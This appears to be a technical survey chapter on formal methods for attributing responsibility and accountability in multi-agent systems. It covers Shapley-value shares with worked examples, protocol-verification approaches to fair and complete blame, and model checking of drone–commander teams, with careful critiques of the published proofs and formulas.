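Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. They start with a strategy for each agent, which may include random choices, and an outcome φ that the agents would rather have avoided. For any coalition A, meaning any set of agents, they define a value:

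v(A) = the lowest possible probability of φ if the agents in A keep to their strategies and all other agents try to prevent φ.

If A contains everyone, v(A) is the probability of φ under the strategies the agents actually followed. If A is empty (∅), v(A) is the probability of φ that would remain if everyone worked together to prevent it. Both probabilities refer to a fixed number of steps.

With n agents in total, the share of agent i is

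D_i = Σ_J [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ],

where J runs over all coalitions that do not include i, and |J| is the number of agents in J.

The formula is easier to understand as a procedure in which all agents start by working to prevent φ, then return to their actual strategies one at a time. Each time, the probability of φ either stays the same or rises, and we attribute any increase to the agent that just switched. An agent's share is its average increase over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the agents in J come before i.

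The total responsibility to divide is v(everyone) − v(∅), which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. In their example, a car is certain to be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, the attributable value is 0.8, because a 0.2 risk of being late was unavoidable.

The two methods give quite different numbers for votes:

| Vote | Degree of each majority voter (Chockler and Halpern) | Share of each majority voter (Mu and Najib) |
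|---|---|---|
| Election, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Election, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Hospital panel, 3–0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Hospital panel, 2–1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In each row, the shares add up to 1. More generally, if the agents together could have made the outcome less likely, at least one of them has a positive share, so these shares leave no responsibility gap. This doesn't contradict Naumov and Tao's theorem about elected dictatorships, because a voter who never had the power to prevent the discharge alone can still have a share of 1/3.

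### Two cars at an icy junction

In Mu and Najib's main example, two automated cars approach a junction from different directions and will crash unless at least one stops. The road is icy, so even if they brake, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

There are four coalition values:

- v({1, 2}) = 1, because neither car brakes.
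- v({1}) = 0.6. Car 1 does not brake, so the best car 2 can do is brake, which fails with probability 0.6.
- v({2}) = 0.2, for the same reason with the cars swapped.
- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance that both brake and both fail to stop.

With two agents, there are only two orders, so each difference has a weight of 1/2:

D_1 = ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64

D_2 = ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24

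The shares add up to 0.88, which is 1 − 0.12. Car 1 has the larger share because braking would have been more effective for it.

If car 2 had perfect brakes, its share would be 0.6 and car 1's would be 0.4. If car 2 had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and car 1's would be 0.8. So an owner who neglects the brakes reduces the car's share of responsibility. As with the heavy lorry, the remedy is to start the model earlier, when the owner could still have repaired the brakes.

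Like responsibility for risk, the shares depend on the agents' strategies, not on whether a crash happens. If both cars brake and slide into each other anyway, each has a share of 0, because they could not have reduced the risk below 0.12.

### How the description of the outcome changes the shares

Mu and Najib state six properties of their shares. Three of them hold for any Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the attributable value. In every order, each agent's charge starts from the probability at which the previous agent's charge ended, so the charges always add up to v(everyone) − v(∅).
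- Symmetry: two agents have equal shares if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- The null-player rule: an agent that makes no difference to any coalition has a share of 0.

The other three properties compare an agent's shares for different outcomes. Sub-additivity means that an agent's share for "φ₁ or φ₂" is never more than the sum of its shares for φ₁ and φ₂. Exact additivity means that the two are equal if φ₁ and φ₂ can't both happen and the agents can avoid both. Monotonicity means that if φ₁ implies φ₂, and φ₂ is avoidable, an agent's share for φ₂ is at least as large as its share for φ₁.

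All three are false. A simple counterexample, which is not in the paper, has a machine that can release a load or hold it, and an operator who steers a released load onto either car A or car B. If the machine holds the load, it hits neither car. Suppose the machine releases the load and the operator steers it onto car A. The coalition values and shares for three descriptions of the outcome are:

| | The load hits A | The load hits B | The load hits a car |
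|---|---|---|---|
| v({machine, operator}) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v({machine}) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v({operator}) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine's share | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Operator's share | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the important row, v({machine}), the machine releases the load and the operator tries to prevent the outcome. The operator can save either A or B by steering onto the other, but can't save both. When the operator alone keeps to the original strategy, the machine can prevent all three outcomes by holding the load.

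For "the load hits a car", the machine's share is therefore

½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1,

and the operator's share is

½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Sub-additivity fails for the machine because its share for "a car" is 1, while its shares for A and B add up to 1/2. Exact additivity fails for both agents, although the load can't hit both cars and the machine could have avoided hitting either. Monotonicity fails for the operator, whose share falls from 1/2 for "A" to 0 for "a car", even though the load hits a car whenever it hits A.

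The proof of sub-additivity contains a reversed inequality. It claims that

min[f + g] ≤ min f + min g,

but the correct sign is ≥. Here f and g are the probabilities of hitting A and of hitting B, and the minimum is over the operator's choices. Each can be 0, so the right side is 0. But if the machine has released the load, f + g is always 1.

Correcting the sign would not be enough to establish the results, because the proofs of all three properties also assume that if no coalition's value falls, no agent's share falls. In the table, the operator's share falls from the "hits A" column to the "hits a car" column, although no coalition's value does. This can happen because shares depend on the differences between coalition values, which can shrink even when the values themselves rise.

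This matters because the people in a dispute can choose how to describe the outcome. The machine's manufacturer would prefer to ask who is responsible for hitting car A, since this puts half of the responsibility on the operator, while the operator would prefer to ask who is responsible for hitting a car. Both calculations are correct, so somebody has to decide which outcome matters. If car A had people in it and car B was empty, "a car" would be a poor description, because it leaves out which car was hit, the only thing the operator controlled. It would be sensible for a contract or safety requirement to fix the description before anything goes wrong.

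### How the model changes the shares

Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide responsibility both before the event (forward) and after it (backward). In their example with three guards, suppose a coalition has value 1 if it can guarantee the prisoner's survival and 0 otherwise. Guard 3, whom every successful coalition needs, has a forward share of 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. After the shooting, guard 3 has a strategic backward share of 1. They warn that these numbers are meant for comparing players within a single game, not for comparing different kinds of responsibility, runs or models.

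Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to three crashes from US road safety records, which they recreate in a driving simulator. For each moment before a crash and each group of vehicles, they calculate the risk of a crash if the group had driven as safely as possible at that moment, the others had done what they actually did, and everyone had driven safely afterwards. They add up these risks over all moments, compute the Shapley values and scale them to add up to 1. The results are:

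| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian who is standing still, while another car drives alongside | the car that hits the pedestrian 1, the other car 0 |
| A car makes a U-turn and collides with an oncoming motorcycle, with another vehicle nearby | car 1/2, motorcycle 1/2, other vehicle 0 |
| A car leaves a petrol station and merges into a lorry on the highway | car 1, lorry 0 |

The motorcycle and the lorry both stayed on their course and collided with a vehicle that crossed their path, but under Niu and colleagues' measure the motorcycle has half of the responsibility and the lorry has none. This is because, in the model, the motorcycle could have stopped, while the lorry could only drive on in its lane. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the law and the conventions of the road, which might well favour the motorcyclist.

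Scaling the shares to 1 also hides how much of the risk was avoidable. At the icy junction, the scaled shares would be about 0.73 and 0.27. They would still add up to 1 even if better driving could have reduced the risk of a crash by only one percentage point.

Dividing responsibility also requires an assumption about what agents would have done if events had gone differently. In an example from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024), a window fitter, Rebeca, can install ordinary or rock-proof glass, and Ada and Julia can each throw a rock at the window. Rebeca installs ordinary glass, and Ada breaks it. Rebeca's share of responsibility is 2/3, and Ada and Julia have 1/6 each, although Julia threw nothing. Once events depart from what actually happened, the method assumes the worst about anyone outside the coalition being considered, so it assumes that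 Julia would have thrown a rock if Ada had not.

Mu and Najib's method gives the same shares if Julia would have thrown a rock. If she would never have thrown one, Rebeca and Ada get 1/2 each and Julia gets 0. Like causal responsibility, their method has the drawback that an investigator has to find out what Julia would have done.

Two models of the same protocol can produce very different shares of responsibility. When several components can act, a model needs a scheduler, which picks which one acts next. In a model of three generals exchanging messages, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann at first found that the scheduler had all the responsibility, because it picked individual actions and so made the generals' decisions for them. They then changed the model so that each general first decides privately and then sends the message. The scheduler's share fell from 1 to 0.08, and the rest went to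 the generals and other components. A modeller who represents "the supervisor presses stop" and "the supervisor allows" as two events for the scheduler to pick from would make the same mistake.

The method can also divide responsibility among moments in time. Ada is driving from Malmö to Västerås but doesn't know the way, and Rebeca knows the way but is very tired. They start at 8:00 and have to arrive by 20:00. If we treat each hour as a separate agent that controls the decisions made in it, only 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 have any forward responsibility for arriving on time. Rebeca can sleep during the other hours, since nothing Ada decides then could affect whether they arrive on time. A designer could use the same calculation to find out when a supervisor needs to be alert.

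### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

So far, the shares have served to judge agents. An agent can also use them to decide what to do. Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent a utility that combines its expected reward with its degree of responsibility. In the simplest version, the utility is

reward − λ × responsibility,

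where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can increase its utility by changing only its own strategy. The designer can also require the strategies to satisfy a temporal formula, so the search first finds the strategies that do and then looks for equilibria among them.

The 2025 paper measures active and passive responsibility separately, using ratios of probabilities instead of Shapley shares. An agent's degree of passive responsibility is the fraction of the probability of all runs avoiding the outcome that comes from runs in which only that agent acts differently. Suppose two players each try to catch a ball with probability 1/2, and both try at once and collide. Runs without a collision have a probability of 3/4. Runs in which the first player skips and the second still tries have a probability of 1/4. The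 first player's degree is therefore 1/3, and so is the second's. Their sum, 2/3, has no particular meaning, whereas Shapley shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk.

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares three other measures: the proportion of possible histories with a certain property, the total probability of those histories, and an entropy measure based on how fast their number grows with their length. In a repeated game where each agent can cooperate or defect, the measures give different results for the same agents. Mu and Oren leave the connection with Shapley values for future work.

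Mu and Najib's 2026 paper replaces the ratios with Shapley shares. The worked equilibria in both papers contain errors. One example in the 2025 paper gives responsibility a weight of zero, and its solution does not satisfy the equations printed above it. The 2026 paper returns to the icy junction and calculates that car 1 should brake with probability 0.42 and car 2 with 0.625. But this calculation gives car 1 a share of 0 whatever it does, which contradicts the share of 0.64 earlier in the paper.

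We can work out a correct equilibrium by hand with simpler rewards. Suppose braking costs each car 1 unit of reward in lost time, and the only other thing a car cares about is its share of responsibility, with weight λ. If car 1 brakes with probability x₁ and car 2 with probability x₂, Mu and Najib's definition gives

D_1 = (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)

D_2 = (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁).

A car that brakes for certain has a share of 0. It therefore brakes if λ times the share it would otherwise have is more than 1. When car 2 does not brake, car 1 saves 0.64λ by braking, so it brakes if λ is above 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Once car 1 brakes, car 2 saves only (0.24 − 0.16)λ = 0.08λ by braking, so it brakes only if λ is above 12.5. The equilibria are:

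| Weight λ | Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.6 | neither car | 1 |
| between 1.6 and 12.5 | only car 1 | 0.2 |
| above 12.5 | both cars | 0.12 |

With the weight of 10 that Mu and Najib use in their example, car 2 still doesn't brake. This may be reasonable, because once car 1 is braking, car 2 can reduce the risk only from 0.2 to 0.12. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how bad a crash would be.

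But setting λ to the harm of a crash doesn't always lead to the right decision. Suppose a crash causes 1.5 units of harm in total. If neither car is braking, car 1 can reduce the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2 by braking. This prevents 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units of harm on average, which outweighs the delay of 1 unit. However, car 1's penalty for responsibility falls by only 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, so it keeps going. Penalizing each car for the full expected harm would make braking worthwhile for car 1, but the two penalties would then add up to twice the harm instead of dividing it between the cars.

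## Will the records show who must answer for a failure?

A verifier needs to know what everyone did to calculate who was responsible and to what degree. After a real accident, an investigator has only the records, and quite different sequences of events can leave the same records. Accountability therefore depends on the evidence a system leaves as well as on how people and machines behave.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) discusses a definition of accountability by Lindberg, who surveyed the social science literature. Under this definition, one party must account for its decisions in some area to another party, which has the right to demand information and reasons and to punish a refusal to give them. Accountability in this sense requires a clear standard of acceptable behaviour and evidence to compare with it, and formal verification can help mainly with the evidence.

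### Fairness and completeness

Much of the formal work concerns security protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages between parties that may not trust each other. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition. A judge examines the evidence and gives verdicts, which must meet two conditions:

- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the rules.
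- Completeness: the judge blames somebody whenever the protocol fails in a way the designer has specified.

*Accountable Bulletin Boards*, by Graf, Küsters and colleagues, uses a version of completeness under which, whenever a stated property fails, the evidence must identify at least one party that broke the rules. Fairness and completeness are each easy to meet alone, because a judge can be fair by never blaming anyone or complete by always blaming everyone.

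Küsters, Truderung and Vogt applied their definition to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions. They found one of the protocols unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

### Two logs of the same accident

Let us add a radio link to the example of the supervisor and the machine. When the alarm sounds, the supervisor must send "stop", and the company that runs the link must deliver it. The machine holds if "stop" arrives. Otherwise it acts and causes harm. If the machine works properly but harm occurs, either the supervisor failed to send "stop" or the link lost it.

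Suppose the log records only that harm occurred. The judge sees the same entry in both cases, so the verdict must also be the same:

| Verdict whenever harm occurs | Fair? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | yes | no |
| The supervisor | no | no |
| The link company | no | no |
| Both | no | yes |

No verdict in the table meets both conditions, but the judge could truthfully blame "the supervisor or the link company". In *AUC*, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) consider such a verdict fair but say it provides a weaker level of accountability, because it only identifies a group with at least one culprit.

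Now suppose the log records every command the supervisor sends and every command the machine receives. After any harm, the judge can follow two rules:

- If the supervisor did not send "stop", blame the supervisor.
- If the supervisor sent "stop" and the machine did not receive it, blame the link company.

As long as this log's entries are true and none are missing, exactly one rule applies to each failure, and that rule identifies the party that failed.

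### What if someone tampers with the log?

The log is reliable only if nobody can delete or change its entries. Graf and colleagues' bulletin board, a public record to which users can only add, makes this assumption easier to justify. Its operators may still cheat, but anyone can then get proof identifying at least one operator who cheated. The board can take up to 500 entries per second, which should be plenty for a supervisor's commands.

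The system must also prevent anyone from writing an entry in somebody else's name. Digital signatures do this as long as each signer's key stays secret, because only someone who holds the key can sign with it and anyone can check the signature. A signature shows only which key was used, so it can't identify the person who used it. Models of protocols usually treat a party whose key has leaked as dishonest, so a proof of fairness doesn't protect a supervisor whose colleague borrowed their login.

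Signatures also can't reveal a missing entry. Suppose the machine receives "stop", acts anyway and records no receipt. The log looks the same as if the link had lost the command, so the judge wrongly blames the link company. An independent recorder at the receiver would solve this. Alternatively, one company could answer for both the link and the machine, so the judge wouldn't need to tell their failures apart.

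### Which rule-breakers should the judge name?

A supervisor's console could also log "stop" while sending "allow". Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, study a small protocol with the same problem. A sender gives a value to the judge and to a go-between, who must pass it on to the judge. If the judge receives two different values, either the sender sent two or the go-between changed one. The protocol verifier Tamarin finds counterexamples to both "blame the sender" and "blame the go-between".

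To fix this, the sender signs the value and the go-between forwards the signature. The go-between can then no longer invent a value, so a mismatch shows the sender is at fault. In our example, the machine's receipt should likewise include the signed command it received.

It would be too much to ask the judge to name everyone who broke a rule, since people can break rules secretly or harmlessly. Künnemann and colleagues therefore look for groups whose rule-breaking caused the failure. A group did so if

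1. the failure occurred and the group's members broke the rules,
2. the failure would still have occurred if everyone else had followed them, and
3. no smaller part of the group meets these conditions.

The result can differ from passive responsibility. If the machine should have held and the supervisor should have pressed stop, and neither did, each is passively responsible for the harm. But neither one's rule-breaking alone was enough to cause it, so the correct verdict is that they are responsible as a pair.

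Under the new conditions, the careless supervisor whose stop button was disconnected is also responsible, despite being unable to prevent the harm. If the supervisor ignored the alarm and a mechanic had left the button's wire cut, either failure was enough to let the harm happen, and each person is held responsible separately.

### How a computer checks the verdicts

A system provides accountability if the verdict based on its records is correct in every possible run. Künnemann and colleagues split this requirement into smaller conditions. In one of their examples, a trusted monitor controls access to patient records. It carries out any request that a doctor has signed and logs it, including exceptional ones such as a request for another doctor's patient, since blocking these could be dangerous in an emergency. The judge blames the doctor if the log shows an exceptional request with the doctor's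 signature, and otherwise blames nobody. With a single doctor, the verifier has to show that:

- exactly one of the two verdicts applies to each run
- a dishonest doctor can get an exceptional request carried out
- if the verdict is "nobody", the monitor has carried out no exceptional request
- if the doctor is honest, no exceptional request can succeed
- an entry that incriminates the doctor can appear only if the doctor is dishonest

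The third condition rules out missed failures, and the last rules out false accusations. Verdicts that name several groups require one more condition. Each condition is a statement about single runs, which existing protocol verifiers can check. Künnemann and colleagues prove that the system provides accountability if and only if all the conditions hold, so any counterexample reveals a real weakness.

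Datta and colleagues (2015) argued in *Program Actions as Actual Causes* that a log alone is not a justifiable basis for deciding who is accountable. Künnemann and colleagues disagree. Their method considers what would have happened otherwise, but the verifier does this in advance by examining all runs of the model, so after a failure the judge can apply the verdict rules to the log alone. This works only if the model includes all the ways the real system can fail.

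### What the case studies found

| System | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and go-between, without signatures | no correct verdict | 395 s |
| Sender and go-between, with signatures | verified | 112 s |
| Certificate Transparency, public logs of website certificates | verified | 41 s and 50 s (two models) |
| Patient records with a chief's approval, original design | two attacks | 5 s |
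| Patient records with a chief's approval, corrected | verified | 3 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, two repaired versions | verified | 97 min and 34 min |

The attacks on the patient records system are relevant to any system in which a person approves someone else's actions. A doctor needed the chief of medicine's signature for exceptional requests. In the original design, only a random number linked the approval to the request. A dishonest doctor could sign a different request containing the same number and attach the old approval, and the log would then incriminate the chief as well. In the corrected design, the approval contains the whole request. A supervisor who approves a machine's plan should likewise sign the plan itself rather than its reference number.

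The same system shows that the correct verdict can be hard to define. Suppose the doctor and the chief collude, but the doctor could also have made the request alone by another route. Under the three conditions, the verdict then includes only the doctor, because the doctor's dishonesty would have been enough by itself. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by comparing what happened only with runs in which the monitor takes the same route.

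Joshua Kroll's proposal, Accountable Algorithms, is for decisions made by authorities, such as checks of tax returns. The authority applies a secret policy, and each taxpayer can use a public log to check that it applied the same policy to everyone. An earlier analysis found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the authority. Adding signatures makes both sides accountable and lets any journalist act as the judge, but the judge still needs an outside source to tell whether the disputed result was correct.

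These verdicts must name each party, so the number of parties is fixed. In *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, Morio and Künnemann (2020) instead use patterns such as "x signed an exceptional request", where x can be anyone. They added the method to Tamarin and applied it to protocols including one for electronic voting. A control room with changing shifts would need a similar method.

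All of these checks treat the dishonest parties as a single attacker who knows everything that any of them knows. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) prove in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* that if parties can misbehave independently and communicate in secret, no judge can always identify everyone who caused a failure. For example, an operator might misbehave only after a secret message from a manager, and the log would look as if the operator had acted alone.

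### When a team leaves a task unfinished

Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, study failures to complete a task. A team is accountable if it was given the task, the task was not done by the deadline, and at some point after receiving it the team had a strategy that guaranteed success. The definition also requires that no smaller team with the same task meets these conditions. The records must therefore show who received which task, and when.

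In one example, a vaccination project needs 6 units of vaccine. Drivers 1, 2 and 3 can deliver 5, 3 and 2 units. The project gives the task to drivers 1 and 2 and, as a backup, also to drivers 1 and 3, but no vaccine arrives. Both pairs could have delivered enough, so both are accountable. Each pair gets half of the total accountability, split equally between its members. Driver 1 is in both pairs and so gets 1/2, while drivers 2 and 3 get 1/4 each.

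Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the accountable teams in time proportional to the length of the history, the number of teams with the task, the size of the model and the length of the task's formula. The individual shares are Shapley values, which are much faster to compute here than usual because the algorithm only goes through the accountable teams, not every possible coalition.

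The paper also proves that the shares are "fair", meaning that they follow the usual rules for Shapley values. This does not guarantee that innocent agents are safe from blame. The symmetry rule is too broad as printed, because it gives two agents equal shares if every accountable team that includes one also includes the other. For example, every accountable pair that includes driver 2 also includes driver 1, but driver 2's share is 1/4 and driver 1's is 1/2. The rule is correct for agents who belong to exactly the same accountable teams.

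Being accountable for a failure is different from having caused it. If drivers 1 and 2 leave their van unlocked and a thief takes the vaccine, the thief caused the failure, but the drivers are accountable if locking the van would have guaranteed delivery. A passing driver with 6 spare units could have saved the project, but isn't accountable because it wasn't that driver's task.

Someone who could not have contributed anything can also be accountable. If the project gives the task only to a team of drivers 1 and 2 and a clerk who can't drive, the clerk gets a 1/3 share of the accountability, because no smaller team had the task. A manager could therefore reduce the drivers' shares by adding names to the team.

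### Did the supervisor have a real chance to decide?

The method treats anyone who breaks the rules as dishonest, even if no human could have followed them. Suppose the log shows that the supervisor never sent "stop", and harm followed. The supervisor broke the rule, so blaming them is fair in the technical sense, even if the alarm sounded only one second before the machine acted. Künnemann, Garg and Backes point out that legal blame also requires intent and foreseeability.

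A better rule and a fuller log can partly meet this objection. The rule could require "stop" only if the alarm has been on the screen for at least ten seconds, and the log could record when the alarm appeared. If the machine acts sooner, the judge blames its manufacturer. The designer can then recheck fairness and completeness with the new rule. The ten-second threshold would have to come from studies of real supervisors. The log should also record what the screen showed and what else the supervisor could have looked up. Dastani and Yazdanpanah note that missing information can be an excuse, but that the excuse is open to dispute if the agent could have obtained the information.

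Even this log doesn't record what the supervisor noticed or understood, and they may have been dealing with four other alarms. It therefore seems better to treat a verdict as a reason to ask the supervisor for an explanation than as a final judgment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise describes accountability as a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone who requests or judges it.

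In *Just culture*, Dekker makes a broader criticism of safety-critical industries, whose guidance on mistakes relies on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He doubts that this is enough, and contrasts accountability that punishes past mistakes with accountability that leads to future changes. Security protocols rely on blame to deter cheats, but a supervisor who overlooks an alarm has not weighed the risk of being caught, so the threat of blame probably prevents few such mistakes. If the logs show that supervisors on every shift miss the same alarm, it makes more sense to redesign the alarm than to blame them.

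## What did model checking show about a team of drones and human commanders?

In *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023) modelled teams of people and drones that search a disaster area. They used a model checker to test rules for who controls a drone and what it may hit if it has to come down. The study extends their 2019 paper with Cirstea by adding new dilemmas and a larger model. The scenario comes from earlier work on rescue systems, such as *Human-UAV Teaming in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, in which Alan, Liu and colleagues demonstrated an algorithm that coordinates drones with people on the ground.

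The model has 11 agents, ten of them in two teams that share airspace. The first team has two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning program. The second has one of each. The last agent is the environment, which tracks wind, rain, ground visibility and the level of risk.

In emergency services, bronze is the operational level of command and silver the tactical one. Bronze commanders watch the video from their drones and change routes, and they can take manual control, for example to drop off medical supplies. Silver commanders work at a base station, where they create tasks and either draw a drone's path themselves or have the planning program do it.

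### A commander with the same parts as a drone

The study uses the model checker MCMAS. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe its input language, in which every agent has four parts:

- local states, which are the situations the agent itself can be in and which other agents can't see
- actions, which everyone can see
- a protocol, which lists the actions available in each local state
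- an evolution function, which determines the agent's next local state from its current one and everyone's actions

People and drones have exactly the same parts. Here are some examples from the study:

| Part | Drone 1 | Its bronze commander |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | on the ground, moving towards a task, above the safe altitude | monitoring the video, requesting manual control |
| Actions | launch, move to the target, warn the commander about the altitude | analyse the video, request manual control |
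| Protocol | on the ground, it can receive a launch command or launch | while monitoring the video, the commander can request manual control |
| Evolution function | if it is moving towards a task and rises above 500 feet, it is next "above the safe altitude" | a commander who is monitoring the video and requests manual control is next "requesting manual control" |

If a protocol allows several actions, the checker explores all of them. The commander can therefore choose any action the protocol allows, but no others. To model a commander who presses the wrong button or forgets a step, the modeller would have to add those errors to the protocol as extra actions.

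Local states also determine what a commander knows. Lomuscio and colleagues define knowledge so that an agent can't tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. So if a commander's local state doesn't record the drone's battery level, the commander knows only what follows about the battery from the other things the commander can observe.

Local states are private, so the bronze commander learns from a drone's actions that it is in trouble. The model assumes that the commander sees these actions instantly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn raise the question of how realistic this is, and say they rely on it only where agents have to coordinate. But a handover of control requires coordination, and a delay of a few seconds could matter most there.

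### Two rules for choosing between harms

A drone that has lost contact with its server for a long time is a danger to others, because nobody knows where it is. It can keep waiting, crash into an empty field, or hit infrastructure, another aircraft, animals or people. To decide which of these the drone may do, the engineer assigns each action one consequence and each consequence a whole number called a utility. A negative utility means the consequence involves some harm.

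The drone then follows one of two rules:

- Utilitarian: an action is permissible if no other action has a consequence with a higher utility.
- Do-no-harm: an action is permissible if the utility of its consequence is zero or more.

As an invented example, suppose the utilities are −1 for the empty field, −2 for waiting, −5 for hitting infrastructure and −100 for hitting people. The utilitarian rule permits only the empty field. This agrees with the study, where it is better for the drone to crash and damage only itself than to wait beyond a reasonable time. The do-no-harm rule permits nothing, although the drone can't stay in the air forever. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use a separate list of utilities for each rule, so an engineer could avoid this problem by giving damage to the drone a utility of zero under the do-no-harm rule.

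The utilitarian rule uses only the order of the utilities, and the do-no-harm rule uses only their signs. Neither uses probabilities, which matter in the study's hardest case. A drone above a football stadium is about to run out of battery. It can crash into the crowd, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft, which might survive the collision. If crashing into the stadium would kill one person and the aircraft carries four, hitting the aircraft kills fewer people on average only if the chance that all four die is below 1/4. The model cannot represent this chance because each action has a single consequence, so the engineer has to estimate it beforehand and build it into the utilities.

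The study also covers a drone that has time for an emergency landing but no empty field in sight, and one that can't evade an intruder on a collision course.

To check the ethical rules, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn gave the drone two extra local states. In the first, it evaluates the consequences, and in the second, it lists the permitted actions and explains why they are permitted. Formula 9 requires that whenever the evaluation produces a particular set of acceptable consequences, the matching list of actions comes next. Similar formulas cover the other sets.

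According to Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, the two extra states don't alter any agent's behaviour. A successful check of these formulas therefore shows only that the drone's list of permitted actions follows from its evaluation of the consequences. None of the printed formulas requires the drone to pick an action from that list.

### May the commander take over?

A bronze commander can ask to fly a drone manually. The drone should refuse if its battery is too low or if it is in its emergency mode, for example because it is avoiding an intruder. Formula 11 is meant to check this. With shorter names, it is

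AG(request → AX allowed).

This formula means that whenever the commander requests manual control, it is allowed in every possible next state. Formula 12 means that once manual control is allowed, the commander has it one step later.

The English requirement is about when to refuse, but formula 11 mentions neither the emergency nor the battery. Its meaning depends partly on what "request" covers, because the names in these formulas are labels for sets of states that the engineer defines in a separate part of the model. If "request" covers every request, the drone must hand over control even in an emergency. If it covers only requests made when the drone is in no trouble, the drone must grant those and may grant or refuse any others. The formula doesn't require a refusal under either definition.

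The condition is in the model itself, where the evolution function allows manual control only if the drone is in neither of the two states. But suppose the engineer had forgotten to put it there, so that the drone always hands over control. Formula 11 would still be true, so it can't detect the fault that it is supposed to rule out. A formula that could is

AG((request ∧ (emergency ∨ low battery)) → AX ¬allowed).

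Formula 25 has the same problem. According to its description, when a drone is in an emergency, the bronze commander knows that manual control is unavailable. But the formula is AG(request → K_commander allowed), which means "whenever the commander requests manual control, the commander knows that it is allowed". This is nearly the opposite, and it again leaves out the emergency.

The formulas for lost contact also leave out conditions. If drone 1 loses contact, the silver commander should stop drone 2 and ask for new routes. The request should succeed only if drone 2 has enough battery and is not in an emergency, and the planning program should plan a route only if drone 2's bronze commander is not busy flying it. Formulas 1 to 8 cover this procedure, but each has the form "if this step happens, that step comes next", and none allows for a refusal. If all eight are true, then in every run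 drone 2 is on its way to a new task exactly eight steps after drone 1 loses contact. If the labels mean what their names suggest, the formulas are true only if drone 1 never loses contact while drone 2 is unavailable.

### Who decides where the drone crashes?

In another dilemma, a drone fails suddenly and can crash in only two places: the team's own hangar, which holds aircraft and critical equipment, or a public car park full of vehicles. The silver commander may know things about the hangar that the drone does not. The requirement is that the drone may hit the hangar only if the silver commander authorises it first, and must otherwise hit the car park. Four formulas express this:

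| Formula | With shorter names | Read out |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | AG(consider hangar → AX ask) | Whenever the drone considers crashing into the hangar, it next asks the silver commander. |
| 14 | AG(ask → AX (authorise ∨ refuse)) | Whenever it asks, the silver commander next authorises the crash or refuses. |
| 15 | AG(authorise → AX hit hangar) | Whenever the commander authorises the crash, the drone next hits the hangar. |
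| 16 | AG(refuse → AX hit car park) | Whenever the commander refuses, the drone next hits the car park. |

Formula 13 matches the requirement as far as it goes, but it applies only to a drone that has begun to consider the hangar. A faulty drone that flies straight into the hangar without considering or asking anything satisfies all four formulas. To rule this out, the engineer could add

¬E[¬authorise U hit hangar],

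which means that there is no run in which the drone hits the hangar without earlier authorisation.

Formula 15 makes the commander's permission binding. Once the commander has authorised the crash, the drone must hit the hangar, even if it then spots an empty field.

Formulas 14 and 16 differ from the English requirement when the commander says nothing. Under that requirement, the drone must hit the car park if it has received no authorisation, even if the commander never replied. Formula 16 covers only an explicit refusal, and formula 14 rules out silence by requiring an answer in the next step. A designer can't make a person answer, so formula 14 is best read as an assumption about the commander. It would be safer to let the modelled commander stay silent and require the drone to choose the car park if no answer arrives in time.

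A step also has no fixed length, so "in the next step" could mean half a second or a minute. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn are aware that people can be slow. They mention fatigue and loss of focus when a commander has too many drones to watch, and suggest that the system should assess whether commanders are fit to take control, perhaps with headsets that monitor their attention. But none of the printed formulas mentions fatigue or attention, and the modelled commanders answer just as promptly at the end of a shift as at the start. (The drone operator in the PRISM model, by contrast, does get tired.)

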